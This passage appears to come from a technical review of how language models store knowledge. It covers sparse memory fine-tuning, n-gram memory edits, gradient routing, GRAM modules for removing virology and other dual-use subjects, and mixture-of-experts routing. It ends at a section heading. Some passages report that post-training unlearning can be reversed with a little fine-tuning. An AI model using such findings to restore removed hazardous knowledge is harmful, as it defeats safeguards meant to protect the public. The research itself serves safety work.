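Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as full fine-tuning and LoRA. On NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, the F1 score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. These percentages are relative to a low starting score. The ordinary model scored about 0.14 when the learning rate was too low for it to learn much, so an 89% fall would leave it near 0.015.

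In a second experiment, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages instead of isolated facts, one passage at a time, with $t = 10{,}000$. All three methods reached the same accuracy on questions about the passages, and the sparse method again caused less forgetting.

### Sparsity and the choice of slots

When Lin and colleagues updated every memory slot that a batch read, the model learned about as well as when they updated only selected slots, but it forgot more. Choosing the 500 slots with the most reads, without the background correction, also caused more forgetting. When they updated only 50 slots, leaving out the correction also reduced learning.

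The choice of background text had a similar effect. Using the TriviaQA questions as the background led to significantly more forgetting, because the score no longer protected slots that other kinds of text use. So a small update reduces forgetting mainly when it avoids parameters that the rest of the model's knowledge depends on. Reinforcement learning also produces sparse updates, but nobody selects the weights this way, which is one reason not to expect the same protection from it.

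Lin and colleagues also estimated how many slots a fact involves by counting those that the model read both for every paraphrase of the fact and for the matching question. There were typically 100–500. The model could often learn the fact with updates to far fewer. For a question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, the shared set had 169 slots, but training 25 was enough for a correct answer. As with edits to MLP weights, these results show only where a new fact can be stored.

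### Different optimisers and base models

The main comparison differs in more than sparsity. The sparse method used plain gradient descent (SGD), while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, a version of Adam. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when every method used AdamW. They also ran the two dense methods with SGD:

| Method | Optimiser | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions |
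|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, almost no learning | SGD | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LoRA, best learning | SGD | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning, best learning | SGD | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts. Full fine-tuning forgot nearly everything with either optimiser, so the choice of optimiser can't explain that result. It matters more for LoRA. With SGD, LoRA's performance drop on NaturalQuestions shrank from 71% to about 36%, but it also learned less.

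The base models also differed, and the one with a memory layer started with higher scores, so it might have forgotten less for reasons unrelated to the sparse method. But when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of that same model, it forgot far more than it did under the sparse method. This is the study's most convincing control because it keeps the architecture fixed and varies only which weights training can change.

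The runs also trained on one fact at a time, which works particularly badly for dense methods, as the earlier comparison of editing orders showed. None of them mixed in older material. The 89% figure fairly measures forgetting when a model must learn immediately from a stream of isolated facts, but it probably overstates the forgetting from a well-designed fine-tuning run.

### Adding memory to an ordinary model

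Most existing models have no memory layers, so they have to be added. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLP layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with memory layers, then trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage this caused. When the modified model was then trained on trivia, it forgot less than a fully fine-tuned model did. However, full fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it learned little in the time allowed, and they didn't test LoRA.

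In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four choices per question. They used AdamW throughout, which removes the difference in optimisers. They also tried keeping the original MLP layers and adding the memory's output to theirs. They chose slots with a rule like TF-IDF that compares a slot's share of the reads in the batch with its share of the reads in background text.

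| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse, memory added to the MLP | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| The same, also training the memory's overall strength | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| Sparse, memory replacing the MLP | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

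The sparse version that forgot least gained 2.5 percentage points on the exam, about half as much as LoRA (4.6) or full fine-tuning (5.4). With TF-IDF, the same version gained only 0.2 points. Giving the memory more influence increased both learning and forgetting, so part of the sparse method's advantage may come from changing the model less. Gupta and colleagues report only one setting each for LoRA and full fine-tuning. A LoRA run stopped at a 2.5-point gain might also have forgotten less, which a comparison at equal learning would test. Lin and colleagues varied the settings of all three methods, and their sparse method kept its advantage.

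### Lookup by wording

In a memory layer, the model's internal vector determines which slots it reads. In Engram, a module that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, the input tokens determine this instead. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, short runs called n-grams. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an n-gram into row numbers, selects rows from a large table. Engram computes a vector from those rows and multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1, which can shrink the vector to almost nothing if it doesn't fit the context. It then adds the result to the residual stream.

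Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables, and a mixture-of-experts model of the same size without them. The Engram model scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (60.4% compared with 57.4%), and on a set of reasoning tasks (55.9% compared with 50.9%). When they switched off the tables in the trained model, it kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer.

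The Engram paper concludes that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge. The evidence doesn't fully support this because, as the paper acknowledges, the rest of the model had never learned to work without them. Engram also responds strongly to names such as "Alexander the Great", so switching off the tables could stop the model from recognising Alexander even if the facts about him are stored elsewhere.

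Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, ran a cleaner test by storing invented personal facts in a 1.22-billion-parameter model, either in about 16 rows of such a table per fact or in a LoRA. Error on unrelated text started at 0.73 bits per byte. Changing the rows raised it by 0.00005, and adding the LoRA raised it by 1.784. The rows' small effect follows from the design, since the model rarely reads the changed rows when processing unrelated text. The LoRA's large effect seems partly due to its training, which repeated a few facts for 1,500 steps each with nothing to preserve other abilities. When Li trained LoRAs on four stronger, instruction-tuned models, the models' average performance on indirect questions about the facts improved.

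This precision also limits what the table can do. A row written for one wording has no effect on a rewording that ends in different tokens, and the table can't combine two facts. It can supply the name of someone's doctor, but not where that doctor works unless someone stores that answer too.

### EngramEdit

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, try to make such edits work across wordings. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model in which n-gram vectors account for 31.4 billion of 68.5 billion parameters. For each fact, the model first writes four rewordings. As in ROME, gradient descent then finds a change to the output at the subject's last token that produces the new answer, here in all the wordings. A final calculation divides that change among the n-grams ending there, by minimising

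$$\sum_p \Big\| \sum_{j \in G_p} u_j - b_p \Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2 .$$

Here $b_p$ is the change that wording $p$ needs, $G_p$ is the set of n-grams the model reads for that wording, and $u_j$ is the change to the vector for n-gram $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common n-grams, which unrelated texts are more likely to contain.

In a simple example, the edit uses a single wording that contains "is the Eiffel Tower", each word counts as one token, and the required change is 1. If we ignore how common the phrases are, the penalties Cai and colleagues chose are 0.41 for two tokens, 0.11 for three and 0.06 for four. The solution puts 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower", 0.31 on "the Eiffel Tower" and 0.57 on the full phrase. A text that shares only the two-token name therefore receives less than a tenth of the change. This protects other texts, but the edit then needs the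 rewordings to reach questions phrased differently.

After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the results were:

| Method | New answer ahead | Ahead in new wordings | True answer ahead for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning MLP weights in one layer | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning n-gram vectors at every token | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuning n-gram vectors at the subject's last token | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
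| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Simple fine-tuning at the subject's last token protected neighbouring facts as well as EngramEdit did, so the protection must come mainly from the choice of n-grams. The rewordings and the joint calculation help the edit generalise. Without the rewordings, EngramEdit's success on new wordings fell to 75%. Fine-tuning the vectors at every token did more damage, much as updating every slot did for Lin and colleagues, but it also changed the original hashed tables, where unrelated n-grams can share a row.

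The edited facts were also more useful in reasoning. On MQuAKE questions that require two facts, the model answered 36.9% correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 12.6% for the best competing method. With four facts, the figures were 15.1% and 9.7%. When the model had to answer directly, it got only 9.5% of the two-fact questions right. Writing out an intermediate answer probably helps because it puts the words that trigger the next lookup into the text. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests.

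EngramEdit stores each change as a separate vector under the exact n-gram and adds it to the original output, so what the model learned in pretraining isn't overwritten. Cai and colleagues tested this by switching off the changes for each fact, which numbered fewer than five on average. The model went back to favouring the old answer on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where the edit had worked. Switching off the same number of other changes reversed none. This clearly shows that the edit's effect comes from those few vectors, but the old fact is still in the model.

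The neighbour test also leaves out a likely side effect on other facts about the same subject. The lookup at "Tower" covers at most four tokens, so the model can retrieve the same vectors for a question about the tower's height as for one about its location. CounterFact's neighbour questions are about other subjects, so they wouldn't detect this.

### Interference inside the store

New facts can still interfere with each other when they share part of the table. In the run of 5,000 edits, 8.7% of facts shared an edited n-gram with another fact, and these facts accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits.

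Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, found the same problem on a larger scale. He trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a built-in n-gram table, to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. Training only the table changed the model's internal vectors for general mathematics problems by 26%, compared with 97% for a single LoRA trained on all seven languages in turn. Most of the table's effect appeared after the first language, and the later languages added little.

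The table protected the original model from the new tasks, but it did not stop later languages from interfering with earlier ones. Average error on the earlier languages rose by 0.305 with the table and 0.300 with the continuing LoRA. Training a new LoRA for each language and merging it into the model roughly halved the increase, to 0.157. Wu ran each method only once, and the methods had different numbers of trainable weights. Changes in internal vectors are also an imperfect measure of damage, since the continuing LoRA changed the mathematics vectors most but reduced the error on the reference solutions.

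### What carries over to dense models

These comparisons show that fine-tuning an ordinary dense model on a narrow stream of facts can badly damage its other knowledge, and that learning the facts doesn't require that much damage. They don't show that the model's existing facts are separable, because sparse fine-tuning, Engram edits and added memory layers all leave most of the original weights frozen. This preserves the old knowledge whether or not it is entangled. Edits to ordinary MLP weights are better evidence of whether facts are separable, because they change weights that the old facts already use.

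The near-perfect protection of unrelated text applies only to models with a separate memory store, either built in or added later. *When to Adapt* (2026), for example, adds one by attaching gated n-gram tables to four layers of a frozen Qwen3-4B. In both cases developers design the addresses that keep facts apart, whereas a dense model has to learn any such separation.

Dense training doesn't always cause severe forgetting, either. In *RING* (2026), the accuracy of full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12% as the number of new documents rose from 20,000 to 100,000, while a method with separate parameters for new memories stayed above 30%. When earlier material was mixed in, the dense methods declined much more slowly, though the method with separate parameters still did best. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared LoRA with continued training of all the weights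 in Gemma-3-1B, using questions about events before and after the model's original cutoff. The smallest LoRAs did slightly worse on both kinds of question, and larger ones matched or slightly beat full training, so allowing fewer weights to change did not by itself preserve more of what the model already knew.

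## Assigning knowledge to modules during pretraining

Developers can keep a subject largely separate from a model's other knowledge by controlling which weights learn from which text throughout pretraining. When they delete the weights for that subject, the model behaves much like one that was never trained on it. The loss in general ability is usually small, equivalent to around 5% of training compute in the main experiments. These experiments test separation more directly than those with memory slots because the model learns the subject and everything else together. In the memory-slot experiments, most of the model was frozen while it learned new facts.

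### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that blocks parts of the backward pass, depending on the training example. The program replaces a layer's output $a$ with

$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and "stop" returns the same numbers but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the model's prediction doesn't change. Only the learning does, because gradients flow back only where the mask is one.

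In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Whenever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradients to all but one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6–18. After training, "California" was the token whose row in the output matrix pointed most strongly along that coordinate. Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida also ranked near the top, even though the researchers had not blocked gradients for those words. Choosing which tokens to route therefore doesn't exactly determine what the model stores in that coordinate.

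Cloud and colleagues also used routing for unlearning, or removing chosen knowledge from a model. They routed 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was hardly selective. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two virology passages. Afterwards, the error was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text, which is a targeted but modest effect.

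### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for one topic and sorts the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights the model uses to predict | Weights the program updates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as the topic | All | Reserved weights only |
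| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |

For text on the topic, the program runs ordinary backpropagation and then discards the gradients of the general weights. For a general matrix, it discards $\delta x^\top$ from the earlier formula but still passes $W^\top\delta$ to the layers below. The original method blocked $\delta$, which also distorted the gradients further down, and it still allowed topic text to update some general weights. The step in the last row of the table prepares the model for deletion of the reserved weights. The model regularly has to predict text without them, so the general weights don't come to depend on them.

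Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block for Spanish, and deleted these after training. Even when 1% of the Spanish text had no label, the resulting model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. A model trained on the same data without the labelled Spanish was better at Spanish, because it learned from the unlabelled 1%. The method also slowed the learning of English, and the final English error was about what the model trained without labelled Spanish had reached after 80% of its training.

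### Absorption

Unlabelled Spanish text updates every weight, so it could have taught Spanish to the general weights. Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the effect that limits this. Labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved weights. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled text on the same topic, which reduces its error, so training pushes the general weights less towards learning the same thing.

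To measure how much Spanish reached the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. In one masked run, 144 million Spanish tokens (20% of the Spanish) were unlabelled. After deletion, that model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. By this definition, filtering always leaks 100%, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

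Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the range is tiny by current standards.

Gradient size only partly explains the low leakage. In a finished model without masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English did, relative to the size of the weights. But its gradients in the general weights were only slightly smaller than those from English. If gradient size alone determined what a weight learned, much more Spanish should have leaked. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too, which fits the earlier finding that the number of weights an update changes poorly predicts its effects.

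### Biology in a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test, training a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, according to Wikipedia's automatic classifier. The researchers reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They compared masking against two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter left out only the biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

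They converted each final error into a compute penalty. If an ordinary model could have reached the same error with 5% less training compute, the penalty is 5%. A good method has a high penalty on biology and low penalties elsewhere:

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

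The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because they trained for the same number of steps on a narrower range of text. Masking worsened results on those subjects by about 5% (6% according to the paper's introduction). It removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, presumably because some biology from the medical and chemical articles was also stored in the reserved weights.

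The 38% penalty on related subjects is much larger. Some of it is unavoidable, since knowing biology helps predict medical text, and even the weak filter lost 7%. The rest suggests that deleting the reserved weights also removed knowledge the model needed for medicine and chemistry.

Strict masking also kept the model from learning biology well, which the table doesn't show. The penalty on biology was already 85% before the reserved weights were deleted, so there was less to remove. When Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons and let biology text update the embeddings and the second MLP matrices too, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, so removal was less complete. This variant changed both the size of the reserved part and how much it shared with the rest of the model, so it's unclear which had limited the learning.

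### Relearning speed as evidence of removal

A model that performs badly on biology may still contain knowledge of the subject. Unlearning methods applied after training often suppress an answer by disrupting a late step in producing it, which leaves the knowledge in place, much as the edits described earlier left the old fact in place. A little fine-tuning can reverse the disruption, and the model then recovers even knowledge that isn't in the fine-tuning examples. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to relearn it from the examples, and it should need about as many as a model that never had it.

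Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology error matched that of a model trained on everything:

| How the biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

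The original dataset contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The masked model therefore needed about two thirds of that number to recover, whereas the RMU model needed less than a tenth. This is good evidence that masking removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it.

The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general subjects, and this general weakness might also have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, chosen to match the masked model's error on general subjects. The masked model still recovered about as slowly as the weakly filtered one, but its biology error fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably easier to restore.

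### GRAM: a core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects in one model. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each block a large core MLP and a small auxiliary MLP for each special subject. The block's MLP output for an input $h$ is

$$E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h),$$

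where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The label on the text determines which module is on, whereas a mixture of experts normally uses a learned router.

On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core, the attention layers and the other shared weights only with a chosen probability $p$. On general text, training always updates the shared weights. It also sometimes switches on and trains a random module, so that the core works both with and without the modules.

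Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. Let $s(\ell)$ be the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reached an error of $\ell$ on a subject. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\text{error of the tested model})}{s(\text{final error of the ordinary model})}.$$

For example, if the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and the tested model's error on virology equals the ordinary model's at step 60,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good at the subject. Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty is roughly one minus this ratio, though they calculated it from models of different sizes instead of one model's progress during training.

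The first test used Simple Stories, a collection of 2 million children's stories in 48 topic categories. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model in which four of the topics, including alien encounters, each had their own module. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data. One was trained on only the other 44 topics, and each of the remaining four was trained on those 44 plus one of the four topics that had modules.

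| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix, separate experts without a shared core MLP | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is consistent with good removal, because the filtered models scored 0.78 without having read any stories on those topics. Stories about aliens use mostly the same words and grammar as other children's stories, so a model can predict much of their text without having read any. GRAM matched filtering on every measure, including recovery after a short fine-tuning run, while the MaxEnt model regained almost all of its performance on the removed topics. DEMix did badly even on the topics it was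 meant to keep, apparently because each expert had to learn basic language from its own share of the stories.

### Four specialised subjects

Roland and colleagues next trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had a module of 49 million weights. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did. GRAM also matched filtering on general text and on the subjects it kept.

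Half of the updates from specialised text also changed the shared weights ($p = 0.5$), so these results did not require complete isolation. The program also trained the GRAM model on the specialised text three or four times as often as it did the ordinary model, which helped the GRAM model retain those subjects. A single 200-million-parameter run without this extra exposure, and with a correction to how the program combined gradients from different batches, scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on retained subjects and 0.69 on removed ones. The extra exposure was therefore probably not essential.

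Switching on all four modules together left performance on virology unchanged, although the model had never trained with all of them on. One training run can therefore produce 16 combinations of subjects. LoRA modules trained on top of a filtered model worked about as well one at a time, but they interfered with each other when combined. The success of single LoRAs also means that a model can learn general material during pretraining and add a specialised subject afterwards in a small set of new weights.

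Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models spend most of their training on general language, which transfers to every subject, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge that general text can't supply.

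The trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post about the work. They ran the two largest sizes only once. The 5-billion-parameter model scored unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to introducing the gradient correction at that size without reducing the extra exposure.

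### Labels and data filtering

All these methods require text to be labeled by subject, as does data filtering, the simplest way to keep a subject out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens, for which a strong filter removed 8–9% of the documents. Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier from the same project that caught 98% of hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

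Absorption gives routing an advantage when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues deleted half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM used and updated every module on unlabelled text, while filtering treated that text as general. On removed subjects, where lower is better, the compute ratio was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. On general text, where higher is better, GRAM was slightly worse, at 0.96 to filtering's 0.99.

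Half the labels were missing at random, which is probably an easy case. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual examples, such as a virology discussion on a cookery forum, and these might be too different from the labelled text for the module to absorb.

Filtering may also be more robust than this comparison suggests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, this increased the compute needed to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000. They also found that filtering could work with noisy labels, given enough pretraining compute. But filtering produces one fixed model, and it doesn't show whether a model that has learned a subject can keep it separate. Its main use in studying entanglement is as a standard for complete removal.

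### From broad subjects to single articles

A virology module may separate virology from the rest of the model, but it doesn't necessarily separate the facts inside it from each other. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) applied the idea on a much finer scale. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source.

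Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. The program used an article's title to choose 100 neurons from the pool at random, and switched on the same 100 every time the model read that article. Every article updated the shared neurons, as in ordinary training, because the program didn't block any of their gradients.

Facts that appeared in only one article were stored mainly in that article's own neurons. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to interference. A shared neuron receives the gradient for a fact when the model trains on its article, but millions of other articles then push the neuron in other directions. The article's own neurons receive the same gradient with far less interference, so they learn the fact first. This reduces the error on the fact, so the shared neurons receive a smaller gradient for storing it. Information repeated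 in many articles stays in the shared neurons because it keeps being reinforced there.

To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's neurons and switched on those of the most similar article. They measured how much more probable the model made the correct answer than plausible wrong ones. This advantage largely disappeared for facts unique to the article but was almost unchanged for facts that other articles also contained. A model retrained without the articles gave similar results. Two unlearning methods applied after training damaged the related facts about as fast as the target facts.

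The model also matched an ordinary transformer of the same size on facts from single articles and on four standard benchmarks (averaging 56.0% against 55.5%). A second model was trained partly on the Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons switched off, it relearned their text as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of one of the ordinary unlearning methods within 10 steps.

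This is some of the best evidence that fine-grained separation is possible with little drawback, but the articles still share weights. Each pool neuron is used for 1.25% of the articles, or about 75,000 of them. An article's particular combination of neurons keeps its facts separate. Switching off that combination doesn't harm other articles, but permanently deleting its neurons would. Deleting one article's neurons would remove, on average, about 1.25 of another article's 100 neurons per layer, and 55 such deletions would remove half the pool.

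The method also depends on choosing the right combination when someone asks a question. The main test identified each question's source article for the program. Each combination covers a whole article, so the method can't remove the Eiffel Tower's location while keeping its height.

### Knowledge that remains in the core

Deleting a module removes only the knowledge that the rest of the model can't supply. Virology overlaps with cell biology, statistics and medicine, much of which a model needs for harmless purposes. If the core learns these subjects from general text, it can still answer some virology questions without the module. Ghosal and colleagues found that even the model retrained without an article could answer some questions about facts found only in that article, apparently by inferring them from related material. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*,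 a summary of the GRAM research, acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

A filtered model has this overlap too, so it is at least partly shared structure and not tangled storage.

The results so far also come mostly from small models, and they mainly measure prediction error rather than what people could do with the remaining knowledge. None of these studies tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its Claude models when it published the summary. By October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had applied routing to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but to isolate unwanted behaviour learned after pretraining, not knowledge.

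### Whether dense mixing is necessary

A language model doesn't need to spread its knowledge of virology over every weight to be good at everything else. Separating subjects reduces general ability by the equivalent of 5–6% of compute in the Wikipedia model, about the same in the Simple Stories model and almost nothing in the best GRAM runs. If models could work well only by mixing all their knowledge across all their weights, the damage should be much worse. As with memory slots, the separation doesn't require local error signals.

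Some sharing is still useful. When Roland and colleagues raised the probability $p$ from 0 to 1 on Simple Stories, the compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics. But it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning. Letting special topics update the core improved the whole model but left more knowledge of those topics in it after deletion. The failure of DEMix and the strictly masked Wikipedia model's poor performance on biology are further evidence that sharing helps. A subject takes a lot of compute to learn in isolation, mainly because it depends on language and general knowledge that other subjects also use.

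At $p = 1$, the core learned enough about the removed topics for fine-tuning to restore nearly all of them. In the Wikipedia model of Ghosal and colleagues, the shared neurons also learned from every article but retained little that was unique to one. The results probably differ because a story topic consists of patterns that recur in thousands of stories, so the core keeps relearning them, while a fact from one article is rare enough that other updates can overwrite it. If so, dense updates don't necessarily spread a fact across all the parameters, at least when some parameters receive fewer interfering updates.

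An ordinary transformer isn't designed to store particular knowledge in a particular place. Searches for facts in trained models suggest that its neurons may still specialise to some extent. These experiments show that much of the mixing in ordinary models is avoidable, but they can't show how much mixing there is.

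## Mixture-of-experts and weight-sparse models

Without labels on the training text, a sparse architecture only partly separates a model's knowledge. In a mixture of experts, each token uses a few of many sub-networks, called experts, but a typical expert handles several unrelated subjects. Forcing most weights to zero gives much smaller mechanisms for simple tasks, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Developers get a cleaner separation by subject when they decide which data trains each expert.

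### How a router selects experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the MLP layer in a transformer block with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a small router. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the usual calculation. The router multiplies a token's internal vector $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $g_i(x)$. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. If $T$ is that set and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer returns

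$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2. The output is $0.5E_1(x) + 0.3E_2(x)$, and the other two experts don't run for this token.

They also learn nothing from it. If $\delta$ is the error that backpropagation delivers to $y$, the gradient for the weights $\theta_i$ of expert $i$ is

$$g_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\delta,$$

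a form of the chain rule that Li, Du and colleagues (2026) use in *Routing in Gradient Space*. An expert outside $T$ has a weight of zero in the sum, so its gradient is zero. The router's own weights for that expert can still change, because all four scores enter the softmax.

This sparsity applies to single tokens and mostly disappears over a training step. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, has 64 experts in each layer and sends each token to eight of them. Each step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so each expert would receive about 525,000 if the tokens were spread evenly. Nearly all the weights can therefore change on every step, as in a dense model.

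All tokens usually share the same attention layers and embedding table. An MLP processes each position separately, so neighbouring positions can use different experts. Attention has to compare tokens, such as "in" and "Tower", and copy information between them, which requires vectors in a common format. Splitting attention into experts would also add little capacity, since the MLP experts already hold roughly 95% of the weights in an OLMoE block. The embedding table supplies a token's vector before any router acts, and it already has a separate row for each token. Information passes between experts through these shared parts and the residual stream.

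### Why balanced use is not specialisation

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the rest stay undertrained. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing term to the training error. A common version is

$$E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i,$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, and $P_i$ is its average router probability. The term equals 1 when use is perfectly even and $E$ when one expert receives everything with certainty.

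This formula does not depend on the content of the text. If half the tokens are about Paris and half are about chemistry, the balancing term is 1 whether the router sends all the Paris tokens to one expert and all the chemistry tokens to the other, or sends half of each to both experts. Balancing can even work against separation by subject. If half of a training set is computer code, an even split forces code tokens into at least half of the experts.

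Li and colleagues tested the difference between using experts evenly and having them specialize, on mixtures of text-classification tasks. For each expert, they measured the share of its gradient that came from the task contributing most to it. Load-balancing terms evened out the use of experts but barely changed this share. Rewarding the router for grouping examples with similar gradients increased the share and raised accuracy by about one percentage point. These were small classification experiments, but the distinction applies to any MoE.

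Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a single expert might end up handling unrelated subjects. First, as in superposition, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, a small batch may contain only a few subjects, so balancing the load within it spreads each subject over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches are large enough to cover many subjects, unless the training program balances the load within smaller portions of each batch.

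### Subjects spread across mixed experts

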